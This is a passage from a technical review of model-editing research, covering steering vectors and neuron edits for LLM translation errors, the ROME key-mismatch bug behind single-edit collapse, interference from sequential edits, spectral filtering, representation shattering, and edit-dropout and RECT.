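Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, had a similar experience with LLaMA2-7B, a general language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They used it to translate between English and German and between English and Chinese. It often answered in the wrong language, especially if the prompt contained no example translation. This happened with 45% of sentences from English to German. With one example in the prompt, this was rare, but the model sometimes repeated a phrase until it reached the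 length limit.

The researchers' main tool against wrong-language output was a vector computed from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 of them. They first ran prompts with ten example translations and recorded each head's average output. Then they paired each source sentence in the examples with the translation of a different sentence, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. They summed the recorded averages of the 32 heads that most raised the probability of the correct translation, taking these to be the heads that matter for translating. They added the resulting vector to the model's internal state at layer 11 whenever it translated.

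The other method changed the activity of individual neurons, meaning single entries of the vector that enters a feed-forward layer's second matrix. The researchers doubled the activity of five neurons that seemed to support translation, and set to zero five that contributed to a phrase when it was repeated but not when it first occurred.

These interventions are not strictly weight edits, because they act while the model runs and leave the stored weights unchanged. But silencing a neuron has the same effect as setting one column of the second matrix to zero, and adding a fixed vector has the same effect as giving a layer a constant term. A constant term is much less selective than a rank-one edit because it shifts every output equally, including those for sentences the model was already translating into the right language.

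Between 70% and 92% of the wrong-language outputs disappeared with the plain vector, depending on the direction. It also did a lot of damage when the target was English. BLEU fell by 33.85% from German and by 37.35% from Chinese. (These are relative changes. The table converts them into scores for prompts without examples.)

| Direction | Wrong language before (%) | BLEU before | Plain vector | Shared heads | Shared heads, spread over layers |
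|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 2.2 | 35.3 | 23.4 | 33.6 | 35.2 |
| Chinese to English | 4.9 | 17.1 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| English to German | 45.2 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| English to Chinese | 32.7 | 16.3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 20.4 |

The German-English test set has 549 sentences, so a rate of 2.2% means that 12 were translated into the wrong language. The plain vector reduced this to 3, which is a small improvement for a loss of 12 BLEU points.

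The plain vector probably made the German in English-to-German translations much worse, even though overall BLEU shows no loss. That score combines the benefit of fixing the output language with the harm to everything else. Before the intervention, the sentences with neither type of error had a BLEU score of 21.9. Afterwards, only about 3% of outputs were in the wrong language, so we might expect an overall score not far below 21.9, but it was 12.5. The gap could have another explanation if the sentences that used to come out in the wrong language were unusually hard.

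With one example in the prompt, the edits lowered BLEU by 15% to 39% in all four translation directions and made repetition 2.6 to 8.3 times as common.

To reduce the damage, Wang and colleagues reasoned that the components behind these errors should not depend on the language pair. They took the 100 highest-ranked heads for each of the four directions and kept only the 12 that appeared in all four lists. This cut the BLEU loss from 33.85% to 4.84% for German to English and from 37.35% to 20.75% for Chinese to English. They then divided the new vector evenly among the 12 heads instead of adding it all at one layer, and the losses fell further, to 0.53% and 14.08%. (A table in the paper's main text labels the English-German results as Chinese-English, which turns the 14% loss into a gain of 77%. The appendix has the right labels.)

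Part of the improvement came from intervening less. From German to English, the final version left 8 of the original 12 wrong-language sentences uncorrected, while the plain vector left 3. But weaker intervention can't explain the English-to-German results, where the final version removed 86% of the errors and BLEU rose to 22.3, about the level of the sentences that had no errors to begin with.

It is less clear whether sharing heads across languages helped. The refined vector uses 12 heads rather than the plain vector's 32, so it may have helped simply by changing the model less. Wang and colleagues did show that 12 heads located for English to German worked far better in the other directions than 12 random heads. But they don't report a comparison of the 12 shared heads with the 12 top-ranked heads for a single direction, including the drop in BLEU for each, which would settle the question.

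In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) offer a different reason for the damage. Across 20 translation directions and several model families, they found that the heads that determine the output language are mostly not the ones that preserve the meaning of the source. They located the language heads by changing the language of the example translations, and the meaning heads by pairing examples with unrelated sentences in the correct language. Wang and colleagues used essentially the second test, so their vector against wrong-language output may have come mostly from meaning heads, though the average outputs would also carry some information about the language. Lasnier and colleagues got LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen models to translate without any instruction by adding vectors for about 1% of the heads of each kind. Since those prompts did not ask for a translation, the experiment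 can't show whether the vectors would harm translations that were already good.

Silencing the repetition neurons barely reduced BLEU. When the silenced neurons were those shared across translation directions, BLEU always changed by less than 1%. The benefit was also small. In German-to-English translation, repetition fell by 39%, but given the size of the test set, that is a drop from about five cases to three. In Chinese-to-English translation, it fell from roughly 41 cases to 31 in nearly 12,000 translations. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found such neurons in four other language models and in ordinary text generation, so they are not limited to LLaMA or to translation.

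The results were weaker on LLaMA2-13B, a larger model of the same family. The plain vector did little to correct the language, and restricting it to shared heads increased the BLEU loss in three of the four directions. Spreading the vector out helped, but one of the Chinese directions still lost 9% in BLEU.

Wang and colleagues also ran the edited 7B model on five general benchmarks and found almost no harm. Its MMLU score rose from 45.9% to 47.0% with the same vector that lowered its Chinese-to-English BLEU score by 14%, so a benchmark of exam questions can evidently miss a substantial loss in translation quality.

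### Later changes to translation models

Nobody seems to have repeated Raunak and Menezes's four tasks with a newer editing method, or tested their two proposed constraints on a translation model. The closest studies adjust a small part of a model using more data than a single correction provides.

*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) does change stored weights in an English-German encoder-decoder model, to improve its choice of pronouns. German has three words for "it", and the right one depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. The experiment trained only the weights that determine where one attention head attends, so that the head would attend almost entirely to that noun from the pronoun. The head's scores on all other words were trained to stay at their original values. With 8,347 training examples,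 accuracy on a pronoun test rose from 81.46% to 86.42%, while BLEU fell from 32.42 to 32.39. The study tuned four heads in each of three versions of the model, and the largest loss among the twelve results was 0.11 BLEU.

This is a much better result than any in the 2022 study, and it's hard to say which difference accounts for it. The tuning used thousands of examples instead of one pair, penalized changes to the head's other scores, and changed where the head attends but not the matrix that determines what it passes on. The test was also easier, because the training examples came from the same collection of texts as the BLEU test set.

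In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual language model. Pronoun accuracy started at 83.14% and rose by 1.00 to 2.72 percentage points, depending on the head and on which word it learned to attend to. BLEU on 10,000 subtitle lines fell from 21.41 to between 20.90 and 21.39. COMET, a learned metric, barely changed, so even the largest BLEU loss, about half a point, may not reflect worse translations.

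*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) changed more of the model, fine-tuning 0.27 billion parameters of LLaMA2-7B in the attention heads most important for translation. BLEU from German to English rose from 24.8 to 37.1, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 46%, whereas fine-tuning the whole model reduced it to 42.6%. Fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen parameters preserved MMLU equally well, so choosing the right heads helped translation, but MMLU was probably preserved because few parameters were changed. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, also report little harm to general competence after editing about 100 neurons in Llama3-8B to stop it from switching languages. Their prompts were chat questions, so they did not measure a change in BLEU that could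 be compared with the other results.

Of the tasks in the 2022 study, only hallucination has a direct alternative to editing. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a translation model on pairs of good and hallucinated translations. This reduced hallucinations in general, not just on one input, and lowered their rate from 0.127% to 0.005%, but the average COMET score dropped by 1.0 point. Adding ordinary translation data to the training mix recovered 0.8 of that point without changing the hallucination rate.

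## Why do language models lose general abilities after one edit or many?

Researchers have identified three possible causes. The first is a mistake in ROME's published code that made some single edits so large that they broke the model at once. The evidence for this is close to conclusive, because correcting the code makes the collapse disappear. The second, for which there is good evidence, is interference that builds up over a long series of edits until the model fails. The third is that edits may distort the internal structure by which a model relates concepts to one another, though this may largely be the same damage measured in another way.

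### How much ability models lose

In 2024, Gu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, all now well out of date. They inserted facts from zsRE and then tested the models on eight unrelated tasks, including school mathematics, question answering, dialogue, summarisation and judging whether a film review is positive. They used four editors, ROME, MEMIT, MEND and Knowledge Neurons. The last of these looks for the neurons that contribute most to a fact and adds scaled word vectors to their weights.

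A single edit with Knowledge Neurons changed less than 1% of LLaMA-1's parameters and reduced its scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks. ROME did less harm per edit, but scores fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, larger batches of edits usually did more damage.

The film-review task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Gu and colleagues had the models write out their answers, so a score near zero suggests that the models no longer wrote anything recognisable as an answer. Other tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options, and a ruined model scores at chance on those. The same kind of collapse can therefore appear as 0% in one paper and 50% in another.

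Newer models also lose general abilities after editing. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested models trained for step-by-step reasoning. Ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy by 2.74 points, and a hundred lowered it to nearly zero. With MEND, accuracy was zero after ten edits. AlphaEdit, which confines edits to input directions that other facts hardly use, did little harm after a hundred.

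The number of edits a model can take before it loses general abilities also depends on what the edits contain. *ManiEdit* (2026) edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with free text instead of short facts, and after 100 edits with either of two existing methods, the model scored nearly zero on three language tasks. *MetaKE* (2026) tested a Llama 3 model over 3,000 short-fact edits, made in batches of 100. The model's scores fell sharply with MEMIT, ending near zero on several tasks, but were considerably more stable with AlphaEdit.

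A model can lose general abilities without its editing scores showing it. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested five pairings of a model and an editing method at their published settings. After 1,000 sequential edits, three of the five scored at chance on MMLU, although every edit still succeeded and locality tests showed no problem.

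The largest edited model in these studies has 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the numbers apply to the much larger models that most people use.

### How one ROME edit could break a model

Yang and colleagues applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of a model and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in LLaMA2-7B. Each count is at most 0.4% of the dataset, too few to show up in an average.

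The facts involved in these edits look ordinary. One GPT-J collapse came from an edit that made Canada a member of FIFA instead of NATO. In the worst GPT-J case, accuracy on PIQA fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, about the level of guessing. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it fell from 61.4% to zero. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subjects of the harmful edits were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt.

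Two groups independently traced the collapses to the same mistake: Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*. ROME's update is Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where k∗ is the subject's key averaged over random preceding texts. According to the derivation,

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The code used the average key in some places but not in others. Elsewhere it used k₀, the key the subject has in the original prompt, with no extra text in front:

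Λ = (v∗ − Wk₀) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k₀).

In the first formula, the denominator is always positive because the same key appears on both sides of C⁻¹. In the second, it is the dot product of two different whitened keys, so it can be negative, or close to zero if they are nearly at right angles. For most subjects, k₀ and k∗ are similar and the mistake makes little difference. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits but 0.04 for those that caused collapse, while the numerator was about twice as large as usual. Going by these averages, the harmful updates were roughly 500 times as large as ordinary ones.

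The faulty update still makes the intended correction. Multiplying it by k₀ cancels the denominator, so the layer returns exactly v∗ for the edited prompt. For any other key k, the output moves by the residual times

(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k₀).

If the numerator of this fraction is 10 for another key and the denominator is 0.04, that key's output moves 250 times as far as the edit required. Such an edit would still pass a test that measures only efficacy.

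The two keys differ because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The first token in a prompt has only itself to draw on, but adding text in front of a subject gives it earlier tokens to use as well. Yang and colleagues found that first tokens in ordinary prompts also have unusual keys, and that putting random text before the troublesome subjects made their keys normal. The model gives nearly the same key to any word at the start of a prompt. In the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits, first-token keys lay an average of 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens.

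LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B automatically put a special marker before the text, so the subject of the edited fact never comes first. These models withstood the edits that had broken GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the same edits made them collapse when the researchers removed the marker. The signal that marks a token's position is only part of the reason for the collapse. Giving the first token the second token's position signal reduced the average perplexity of the collapsed GPT-2 XL models from 19,878 to 1,398, but hardly helped GPT-J.

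The follow-up study then repeated the edits using the average key throughout the formula. The table gives the highest perplexity the study reports after a single edit from the collapse cases.

| Model | Before editing | Original code | Consistent keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 |

(An appendix gives a maximum of about 179,000 for GPT-2 XL's collapse cases, so the size of the worst failure is uncertain.) Changing only the keys in the formula stopped the same edits from causing collapse, which is strong evidence that the keys were the cause. The 21 subjects that broke LLaMA2-7B end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and nobody has shown why this gives them unusual keys.

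This fault probably doesn't explain the damage to Raunak and Menezes's translation model. They edited an encoder, whose bidirectional attention lets the first token draw on the whole sentence. Yang and colleagues found no unusual first-token keys in the encoder of T5-3B, which has the same kind of attention.

### What the corrected code left unsolved

The corrected code no longer breaks the model on these subjects, but it often fails to make the edit. On the collapse cases, efficacy was 5% for GPT-2 XL, 31% for GPT-J and 19% for LLaMA2-7B. The corrected code attaches the new value to the average key, but the test prompt produces the unusual first-token key, which the edit hardly affects. To get around this, Yang and colleagues put random text before the prompt when using the edited model. Efficacy rose to 100% for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91% for LLaMA2-7B, but paraphrase success was still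 only 17% to 33%. Anyone using the edited model would also have to know which prompts need the extra text.

The correction does not stop a gradual decline either. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J, first separately and then in sequence. With the corrected code, 80.6% of neighbouring facts stayed intact after separate edits and 59.5% after the sequence. With the original code, only 52.1% stayed intact after the sequence, and efficacy fell to 62.4%, compared with 97.9% for the corrected code. They acknowledge that performance on other tasks still deteriorates at scale, which they call an inherent limitation of ROME.

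Gu and colleagues saw ROME's scores decline on zsRE edits, but Yang and colleagues found no abnormal perplexities when they used ROME to make single zsRE edits to GPT-J. These earlier results also point to a second cause, because the coding mistake is unlikely to explain the decline.

The other result concerns MEMIT. Yang and colleagues took the 107 distinct edits that had each caused a collapse on their own and applied them one after another. They did the same with 107 ordinary CounterFact edits. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B, which had a perplexity of 37.25 before editing.

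| Method | Perplexity after ordinary edits | Perplexity after hard edits |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |
| ROME (original code) | 37.5 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |

MEMIT collapsed on the hard edits even though its formula can't divide by a tiny number. For a single edit, its denominator is 1 + k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗, up to a weighting factor, so it can't be less than 1. Something else must make these subjects difficult when the edits are made in sequence. Fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model on both sets, so they can damage it even without unusual subjects.

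### Why many edits do more damage than their number suggests

Gu and colleagues measured how far ROME moved the weights of GPT-2 XL. They used the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the weights.

| Edits | Manhattan distance | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079.2 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072.2 | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245.3 | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,247.5 | 52.2% |

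After fifteen edits, the total change to the weights was seven times as large as after one. It would have been fifteen times as large if every edit had pushed the weights in the same direction, and about four times as large if the edits had been independent and of similar size. So the edits partly cancelled, but less than independent edits would have.

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of ability to overfitting, meaning that the model fits the new facts too closely and generalises poorly to other tasks. Their figures show that the weights changed a great deal, but a large change isn't necessarily harmful. The figures also don't distinguish overfitting from interference, which would likewise do more damage as the changes grew.

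In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test by inserting the same facts together instead of one at a time, with up to 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. Batch editing still worked after 10,000 edits, whereas sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed after 2,000, so the number of facts can't be what breaks the model.

The difference lies in what each calculation takes into account. For a new key kₜ with residual rₜ, sequential MEMIT adds

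rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + C)⁻¹.

Because C stays fixed, this update does not account for earlier edits. A batch edit uses all the new keys and their residuals at once, so if two subjects have similar keys but need different values, it finds one compromise for both. A sequential editor corrects the first subject, disturbs that correction while correcting the second, and keeps the weight changes from both steps.

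Some sequential methods add the earlier edited keys to C. This protects earlier facts, but the method still doesn't revise the changes it made for them. Liu and colleagues showed that if keys and residuals stay below a fixed size, the upper bound on the norm of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits without this protection, but only logarithmically with it. For the batch solution, the bound doesn't depend on the number of edits. The actual norm might be much smaller than these bounds.

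The researchers then derived a sequential update that reaches the batch solution after every edit. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% on MMLU after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 70.5% after 10,000, when efficacy was still 91.3%. Filters such as RECT, which trim each update after an ordinary editor has computed it, delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

These results are good evidence that the way edits accumulate causes the decline, but the comparison changes two things at once. To match the batch solution exactly, the new method must compute every key and residual with the original weights, while an ordinary sequential editor computes them with a model that previous edits have damaged. Some of the improvement may come from using the original weights and not from the better way of combining edits. Rerunning an ordinary editor with keys and residuals from the original model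 would separate the two effects.

This kind of damage could also compound. Liu and colleagues note that keys and residuals can grow along with the weights, which breaks the assumption behind their bounds. Larger residuals lead to larger updates, which make the next residuals larger still. This would explain why a model can seem unharmed for thousands of edits and then fail quickly. In the version of MEMIT that protects earlier keys, the weights grew enormously at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply.

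The number of separate editing operations appears to matter as well as the number of facts edited. AlphaEdit failed within 2,000 edits when Liu and colleagues made them one by one. In another study, which made edits in groups of 100, it lasted until about 8,000 edits, or only about 80 operations. The two studies differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Do edits damage the strongest directions in the weights?

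That other study, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, proposes a more specific account of the harm. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along one direction, vᵢ, multiplies this by a number, σᵢ, and writes the result along an output direction, uᵢ. Zhang and colleagues argue that general abilities depend mostly on the dominant parts, those with the largest σᵢ, and that repeated edits corrupt these parts.

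First they rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B from the dominant parts alone. The parts that made up the top 5% of the sum of all σ recovered about 62.6% of the model's original performance on four language tasks. Some of those tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that could only reply in the right format would still get about half of those answers right, which makes the 62.6% less impressive.

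In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers divided the input directions into ten groups, each accounting for a tenth of the sum of σ, and added random changes of the same overall size to one group at a time. Changes to the two most dominant groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest three made almost no difference. However, dominant groups contain fewer directions than weak ones, so the same total change is more concentrated in them, which could account for part of the difference.

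Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. General abilities deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20, when the dominant input directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. This rotation fits the theory, but the timing fits less well. Their measure of the dominant parts as a whole dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the abilities were already declining, although the individual directions rotated more gradually.

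The rotation may also result from the growth of the weights. Once the accumulated edits are much larger than the original matrix, they determine the edited matrix's dominant directions. In one GPT-J layer, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the norm from 105.5 to 20,947, so the original matrix contributed very little to the final one.

The study's remedy, REVIVE, filters each update before adding it to the weights. It works as follows:

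1. Decompose the current weight matrix and select the k largest parts that together make up a chosen share of the sum of σ. The experiments used 10%.
2. Express the proposed update ΔW in the same directions. The coefficient uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ gives the amount that the update adds from input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ.
3. Set this coefficient to zero if either direction belongs to one of the k protected parts, and add the rest of the update to the weights.

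The filtered update leaves the protected parts unchanged because it produces no output for their input directions and adds nothing along their output directions. However, the edit can weaken if the new value requires one of the protected output directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested REVIVE with 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Without REVIVE, general performance fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and RECT, and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. With it, the edited models kept an average of 86.34% of their original performance after all 10,000 edits. REVIVE also raised MEMIT's efficacy on zsRE from 0.08% to 83.45%, so its filter preserved far more edits by preventing the collapse than it weakened.

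Without REVIVE, MEMIT left the model in poor condition, even though its efficacy on CounterFact was 62.3%. This measure only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, so even a broken model can pass about half the time. On the same dataset, REVIVE increased the share of neighbouring facts that stayed intact from 48.1% to 62.2%, compared with 89.7% in the unedited model, so many nearby facts were still damaged.

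REVIVE also improved AlphaEdit, which suggests that protecting directions in the weights adds something to protecting the keys of known facts. It is less clear that general abilities reside specifically in the dominant parts of the weights. Those parts may simply act on the input directions along which typical keys are longest, and the interference formula already predicts that changes there do the most harm. Comparing REVIVE with a filter that protects those input directions could test this, provided both filters remove the same share of each update.

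### A competing account based on weak directions

Ren and colleagues study the vectors a layer produces rather than its weights, and locate the weakness in directions where these vectors hardly vary. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the spread in the direction of greatest variation was 57 million times that in the direction of least. Even a small edit can therefore shift the vectors in a low-variation direction by far more than they usually vary there. They argue that this disrupts the geometry that later layers rely on.

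For each direction, Ren and colleagues divide the size of the change by the usual size of the signal. This ratio will be large when the usual signal is almost zero, even if the model doesn't use that direction for anything. They acknowledge that a large ratio doesn't by itself imply failure. Higher ratios correlated with lower edit success for ROME and MEMIT, but not significantly for AlphaEdit. These correlations concern editing scores, not general abilities.

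Zhang and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this account. Random changes in weak directions of the weights did little harm, and REVIVE steers edits into such directions yet preserves most of the model's abilities. These results don't directly refute the account, because weak directions in the weights may not be the same as weak directions in a layer's output. But Zhang and colleagues changed chosen directions and measured the effect on performance, which is better evidence about causes than a correlation.

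### Representation shattering

The third proposed cause is damage to the way a model arranges related concepts. For example, language models often represent the months of the year as a ring, with neighbouring months close together. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, propose that an edit damages such an arrangement when it forces one item into a new place. The model then makes mistakes about other facts that depend on the arrangement, even though nobody edited them.

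To test this, they trained a small two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three unrelated circular orders. The training text consisted of random walks through this world, with facts such as which entity is two places clockwise from another in the first order. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the order. It was nearly as accurate on facts it could infer only by reversing a relation, and its internal vectors formed a ring.

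They then used ROME to correct facts the model had got wrong. On average, each correction lowered recall by about 22 percentage points and accuracy on combinations of two relations by about 30. They measured distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after an edit. Accuracy fell more when the distortion was greater (r² = 0.905).

Next they inserted false facts that moved an entity by one to four places. The table gives the effects on an order that the edit should not have changed.

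| Places moved | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

Some changes to related facts are reasonable after an edit, since moving one entity in an order contradicts what the model has learned about its neighbours. That doesn't justify these losses, because the orders were unrelated. However, all three orders contained the same entities, and a two-layer model has little capacity to represent them separately, so a larger model might protect unrelated facts better.

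Nishi and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to make 36 edits to facts such as which month comes eight months after January, with new answers that were one, two or three months too early. The larger the error, the more the ring of months lost its shape and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU whose exam questions mostly have nothing to do with months.

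The size of the edits could explain this more simply. A more distant answer probably needs a larger residual, which causes more interference. That interference could separately break the ring and cause the wrong exam answers. Nishi and colleagues regard their results as compelling evidence for a causal link but don't claim to have proved one. A fairer test would compare near and distant edits that disturb the layer's other outputs equally. If the distant edits still did more harm, the arrangement of concepts would matter in its own right.

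## Does dropping part of the edit protect the rest?

Setting random parts of an edit to zero removed at least 80% of the fall in BLEU score in Raunak and Menezes's translation model. Much of that benefit may come from weakening the edit. Later methods choose which parts to drop, and some preserve general performance over thousands of edits. But nobody seems to have compared them with scaling down the whole edit to the same strength.

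### What edit-dropout does to the update

Ordinary dropout sets a new random selection of activations (the outputs of a layer) to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. After training, the network uses them all. Edit-dropout instead selects some of the weight changes at random, once, and discards them permanently.

Let Δ be the update from the rank-one formula, and suppose we independently keep each entry at its original size with probability q and otherwise set it to zero. The average change in every output is then q times the change under the full edit. On average, the edit therefore adds only a fraction q of the residual at the edited key, and its interference with other keys shrinks by the same factor.

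The random choice also adds noise. For a key k, the change in output i is the sum of the terms Δᵢⱼkⱼ whose entries survive, and each term contributes a variance of q(1 − q)(Δᵢⱼkⱼ)². Adding the squared averages and the variances over all outputs and all sampled keys gives

expected disturbance = q²D + q(1 − q) Σⱼ Cⱼⱼ|Δⱼ|².

Here D is the disturbance from the full edit, Δⱼ is column j of the update, and Cⱼⱼ is the jth diagonal entry of C, which is large if the sampled keys tend to have large values at input j.

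Multiplying the whole update by q would disturb the sampled outputs by exactly q²D. The second term comes from the noise and is never negative, so random dropping disturbs these outputs at least as much, on average, as scaling the edit down to the same average strength.

In the earlier example with two inputs, the update was (0.2, 0.8) and the disturbance was 0.8. With q = 0.5, edit-dropout has four equally likely results.

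| Surviving update | Change for the edited key | Total disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Halving the whole update also moves the edited output by 0.5, but the disturbance is only 0.2. Ordinary dropout usually enlarges the remaining entries to compensate for the dropped ones. Here, doubling the remaining entries would restore the average change to 1 but raise the average disturbance to 1.6, twice that of the full edit.

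The edited key's output varies much less in a wide layer. If 4,096 inputs contributed equally to the edit, randomly keeping about half of them would deliver about half the residual, with a standard deviation of 1.6% of that amount. If only four inputs contributed, the standard deviation would be 50%, and the repair's success would depend heavily on chance.

Dropping entries can even increase the damage. Suppose 99 stored keys are (1,1) and one is (1,−1), and the edit should raise the output for (1,−1) by 1. The best update is (0.5, −0.5). Its two parts cancel for every common key, so only the intended output changes, and the disturbance D is 1. If one part is dropped, all 99 common outputs change by 0.5. With q = 0.5, the expected value of D is 12.75. Rank-one edits favour directions that other keys rarely use, and these directions often depend on such cancellation.

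### Is it just a smaller edit?

These formulas suggest an explanation, which Raunak and Menezes don't discuss, for the translation results. A translation model only has to rank "Yards" above "Meter", which may take only a fraction of the residual needed to reach the new value v∗ exactly. If so, the full edit is larger than necessary, and anything that shrank it would protect BLEU without undoing the repair.

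Edits to language models often overshoot. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, but gave the inserted answers 0.87 after ROME edits and 0.61 after MEMIT edits. Raunak and Menezes take v∗ from a sentence the model already translates correctly, so their edits may overshoot less. But two of their four edits repaired every test input even with edit-dropout, so those two were evidently stronger than necessary.

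Shrinkage would also explain why edit-dropout removed a similar share of the BLEU loss in all four cases, provided the researchers used the same dropout ratio in each. If the loss grew with the square of the edit's size, scaling the edits to between 31% and 45% of full strength would produce the reported reductions. The squared relationship is a crude assumption, since nobody has measured how BLEU depends on edit size.

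The researchers probably did not enlarge the surviving entries. According to the formula, enlarging them would have raised the expected disturbance above that of the full edit, but BLEU improved.

A direct test of all this would be to scale down the whole update by a constant factor, chosen so that the edit repairs as many test inputs as edit-dropout does, and then compare the two methods' BLEU over several random draws. If the scaled edit scored as well, there would be no reason to use random dropping.

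In a single layer, even a carefully chosen mask can't outperform this control. For any change a masked update makes to the edited key's output, the rank-one formula gives an unmasked update that makes the same change and disturbs the sampled keys no more than the masked update does. A mask can do better only through factors the formula leaves out, such as inputs unlike the sample, the effect of later layers, or how successive edits combine.

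### Keeping the largest relative changes

The best-known method of selective dropping is RECT ("relative change in weight"), from the paper in which Gu and colleagues documented the loss of general abilities. It computes the ratio |ΔW/W| for every entry of an update, keeps the entries with the highest ratios unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

Gu and colleagues based this on how unevenly ROME changes the weights. Across 100 single zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL, only 20% of the entries changed by more than 7.7% of their original value. They took the small changes to be minor contributions or noise that makes the model overfit the edited fact.

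Gu and colleagues applied RECT to ROME and MEMIT edits. Keeping the top 40% of entries preserved over 94% of efficacy and paraphrase success and improved locality. Keeping only the top 20% noticeably weakened the edits. On GPT-2 XL, RECT protected summarisation and question answering, and dropping more entries generally increased the protection. It helped less with judging film reviews. They left open whether RECT would work for larger numbers of edits.

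One of the study's baselines keeps a random 40% of the update's entries, which amounts to testing edit-dropout on language models. Another compresses the update with principal component analysis. RECT had better editing performance than either. The random baseline's weaker result isn't surprising, because it delivers only about 40% of the residual unless the remaining entries are scaled up. RECT keeps the entries with large relative changes, which probably account for a disproportionate share of the edit, so it weakens the edit less. A fairer comparison would match the methods on efficacy and then compare how much general ability each preserved.

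Ranking entries by relative change is also odd, because the interference formula contains ΔW but not W. A change of 0.01 has the same effect on the layer's output whether the original weight was 0.001 or 1, yet RECT would score the change to the smaller weight a thousand times higher. This may still be sensible if small weights matter less to the network for some other reason, but Gu and colleagues don't compare it with ranking by absolute change.

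RECT does poorly on long runs. *SCAN* tested it with 1,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100.

| Model | MEMIT efficacy (%) | RECT efficacy (%) | AlphaEdit efficacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5.00 | 7.23 | 55.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.30 | 42.60 | 91.90 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 10.35 | 97.65 |

After 2,000 edits, RECT's accuracy on general benchmarks was close to zero. This agrees with RECT's early collapse in the REVIVE experiments.

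One reason may be that RECT filters each update independently of earlier ones. If every edit changed a randomly chosen 40% of the weights, ten edits would leave only 0.6% untouched. In practice the selections overlap, because small weights tend to have large relative changes. This leaves more weights untouched but changes the same ones repeatedly.

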